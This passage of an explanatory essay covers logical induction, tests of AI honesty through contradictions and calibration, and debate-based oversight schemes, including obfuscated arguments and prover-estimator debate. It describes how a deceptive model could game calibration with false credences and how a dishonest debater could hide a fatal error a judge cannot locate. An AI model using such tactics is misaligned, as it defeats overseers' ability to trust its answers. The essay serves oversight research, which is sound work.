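This happens even though no one knows which digit is right. Another theorem shows that if no efficient method can pick out places where a 7 is more or less common than one in ten, the price of "the digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader who kept selling would gain an average of 5 cents per share.

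The market also has to price sentences that will never be proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing shares differently. Suppose a theory proves that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either of them. A trader who buys ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5 for holdings that must be worth at least $10. The trader gets credit for that gain even though neither sentence will ever be proved.

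These results have a serious limitation: they describe only what happens eventually and set no limit on how many days the prices take to become reasonable. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still meet the criterion. The criterion therefore can't show that a particular credence is sensible today. It also doesn't help a reasoner choose what to think about next, which was Watson's problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, offers logical induction as only a partial solution, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They did establish that a reasoner with limited computing power can, in the long run, have well-behaved credences about calculations it hasn't finished.

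### What an inconsistency shows

An honest answer about the distant digit of π is that the model hasn't calculated it and gives each possibility about 10%. The last section's definition, which calls an answer honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable, is too weak here. Even applied to the model's actual credences, it would count a bare "7" as honest, because all ten digits are tied. But that answer would be misleading, because it suggests that the model has worked the digit out. When an answer needs computation, the model should state its credence and whether it has done the computation.

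An overseer might test a model's honesty by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. Suppose a model predicts that the fire exit will be locked in three weeks and, in a separate conversation, that the vault's backup battery will be in test mode then. The control program's rules make it impossible for both to be true, but only a simulation of the three weeks would show this. The model may have made both guesses honestly, just as Frege sincerely believed axioms that contradicted each other.

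A contradiction is better evidence of deception when a single easy step exposes it. Suppose, for illustration, that honest models contradict themselves on 2% of easy pairs of questions and deceptive models on 20%. A contradiction on an easy pair then multiplies the odds of deception by ten. If both kinds of model contradict themselves on half of the hard pairs, a contradiction on a hard pair leaves the odds unchanged.

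The overseer can show the model the missing steps, or give it more time, and ask again. An honest model should then correct at least one of its answers, but a careful liar would do the same. Consistent answers don't establish honesty either, since a model that always reports what a person would believe can be perfectly consistent.

Another test is calibration, which compares a model's credences with how often its claims turn out to be true. This works only for questions that someone can eventually answer, and Garrabrant and colleagues identify two further problems. First, a reasoner can cheat by assigning false credences. If too few of its "80%" claims come true, it can improve its record by also saying "80%" about claims it is sure are true. Second, a good reasoner can appear poorly calibrated when answers depend on one another. If a billion claims all depend on whether the same distant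 digit is even, a reasonable credence in each is 50%, but either all of them will be true or none will.

### Which answers a weaker judge can check

The overseer can check some answers without relying on the model's honesty. For example, she can multiply the proposed factors of a 600-digit number or run a Lean proof through a checker. Either check settles the mathematical question, even if she doesn't know how the model found the answer.

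The best move in a long game usually has no such certificate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest in *AI safety via debate* that a second AI system could look for flaws in the first system's answer. A novice can't judge a move recommended by a strong Go program, but another copy of the program can play the best reply it can find, and the two can continue until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score. One game doesn't prove that the first move was best, but it is good evidence if both sides played as well as possible.

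In the general version of debate, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say this hypothesis has to be tested in each setting.

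"AI Safety via Debate" also describes debate in terms of complexity theory. Let H be an efficient check that the judge can carry out on a question q. If one system gives her a certificate x, she can check H(q, x), which lets her verify answers to problems in NP. In a debate, an opponent can reply with y, so the first system wins only if it has an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every possible y.

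Debate with perfect play and a polynomial number of turns can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include finding perfect moves in games with a limited number of moves and working out the results of very long simulations.

The fire exit example shows how a debate about a simulation works. If the control program takes one step per second, it takes 1,814,400 steps in three weeks. Suppose Alice says the exit will stay locked and Bob says it will open. Alice states what the program's complete state will be halfway through. Bob says which half of her account contains an error, and Alice then gives the state at the middle of that half. After at most 21 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the overseer can check against the program's rules. The method needs a deterministic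 program, because with a random one Alice and Bob could both be honest and still get different states.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate on images of handwritten digits. Two agents revealed pixels to a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. A debate about how a coin landed would be useless if nobody ever revealed the coin.

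### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems but not what they called *obfuscated arguments*. In their summary, also available in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, they explain that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

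The standard example uses a number like the 600-digit product. Alice claims that it is prime. The Miller–Rabin test, which is efficient, shows both debaters that she is wrong. But Alice defends her claim by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, and Bob can't tell which without factoring the number. When he picks a range, Alice divides it again. The smaller factor has about 300 digits, so reaching it by halving takes roughly 1,000 choices. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of making every choice correctly is about 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, so he will almost certainly challenge a true statement and lose.

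In the debate about the fire exit, both sides could run the simulation and see where their accounts diverged. Here, finding the error itself requires computation. A judge who knew the Miller–Rabin test could use it to settle this example, but many arguments have no similarly quick test.

Irving and colleagues' original theory avoided the difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can take exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, this would mean documentation that justifies every part of the code. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long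 to produce, even when the version an AI system could check is short.

### Letting the critic give probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), tries to solve this by no longer requiring Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each part a probability. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that part down further. The process repeats until a human judge can decide a claim directly. Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error, but only if she correctly names its direction.

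Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it doesn't contain the smaller factor. If nobody knows which range contains it, Bob can say that exactly one of her claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If a judge could check the claims at once and Alice always said that 90% was too low, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. Much like the price of 10 cents for a digit of π, Bob's probabilities don't have to reveal the answer, as long as Alice can't find a profitable bet against them.

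Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward for wrong answers low. He needs more computation than Alice, and the extra amount includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of parts at each stage. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him.

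For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every part of her own argument correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing.

For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. About 100 of those 400, or one in four, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, a 10% doubt about each could defeat it, so ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of times the debaters break claims down. With d = 5, this is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and one in a million for ρ = 10. Training on such small differences in reward would take a great many debates.

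When an argument is unstable, Alice can lose even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer kind of error, because an honest Bob can still defeat wrong arguments. Their guarantees also apply on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer in an individual debate.

An earlier version of the paper's main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. Experiments so far have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, with some encouraging results. It isn't yet clear how well the method would work with people, who can make systematic mistakes.

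*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is part of the research on how much human input reliable oversight needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters can play honestly and still disclose information they shouldn't through the transcript, so a debate that reaches a correct verdict isn't necessarily harmless.

### When the proof is right but the statement is wrong

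Prover-estimator debate is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, because one false step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument, which a computer could check exactly, and use probabilities for the rest.

However, as with the Lean proofs of open problems, somebody has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the overseer meant. Adamczewski and Bloom could settle the formal version of each conjecture before any model tried to prove it. An overseer with a new question about a vault may have to write the formal statement herself, or let the model write it. Suppose she wants to know whether the fire exit will stay locked for 21 days, and the model proves that it is locked at every time t from 0 to 21. If the control program measures t in seconds, the proof can be valid but cover only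 21 seconds.
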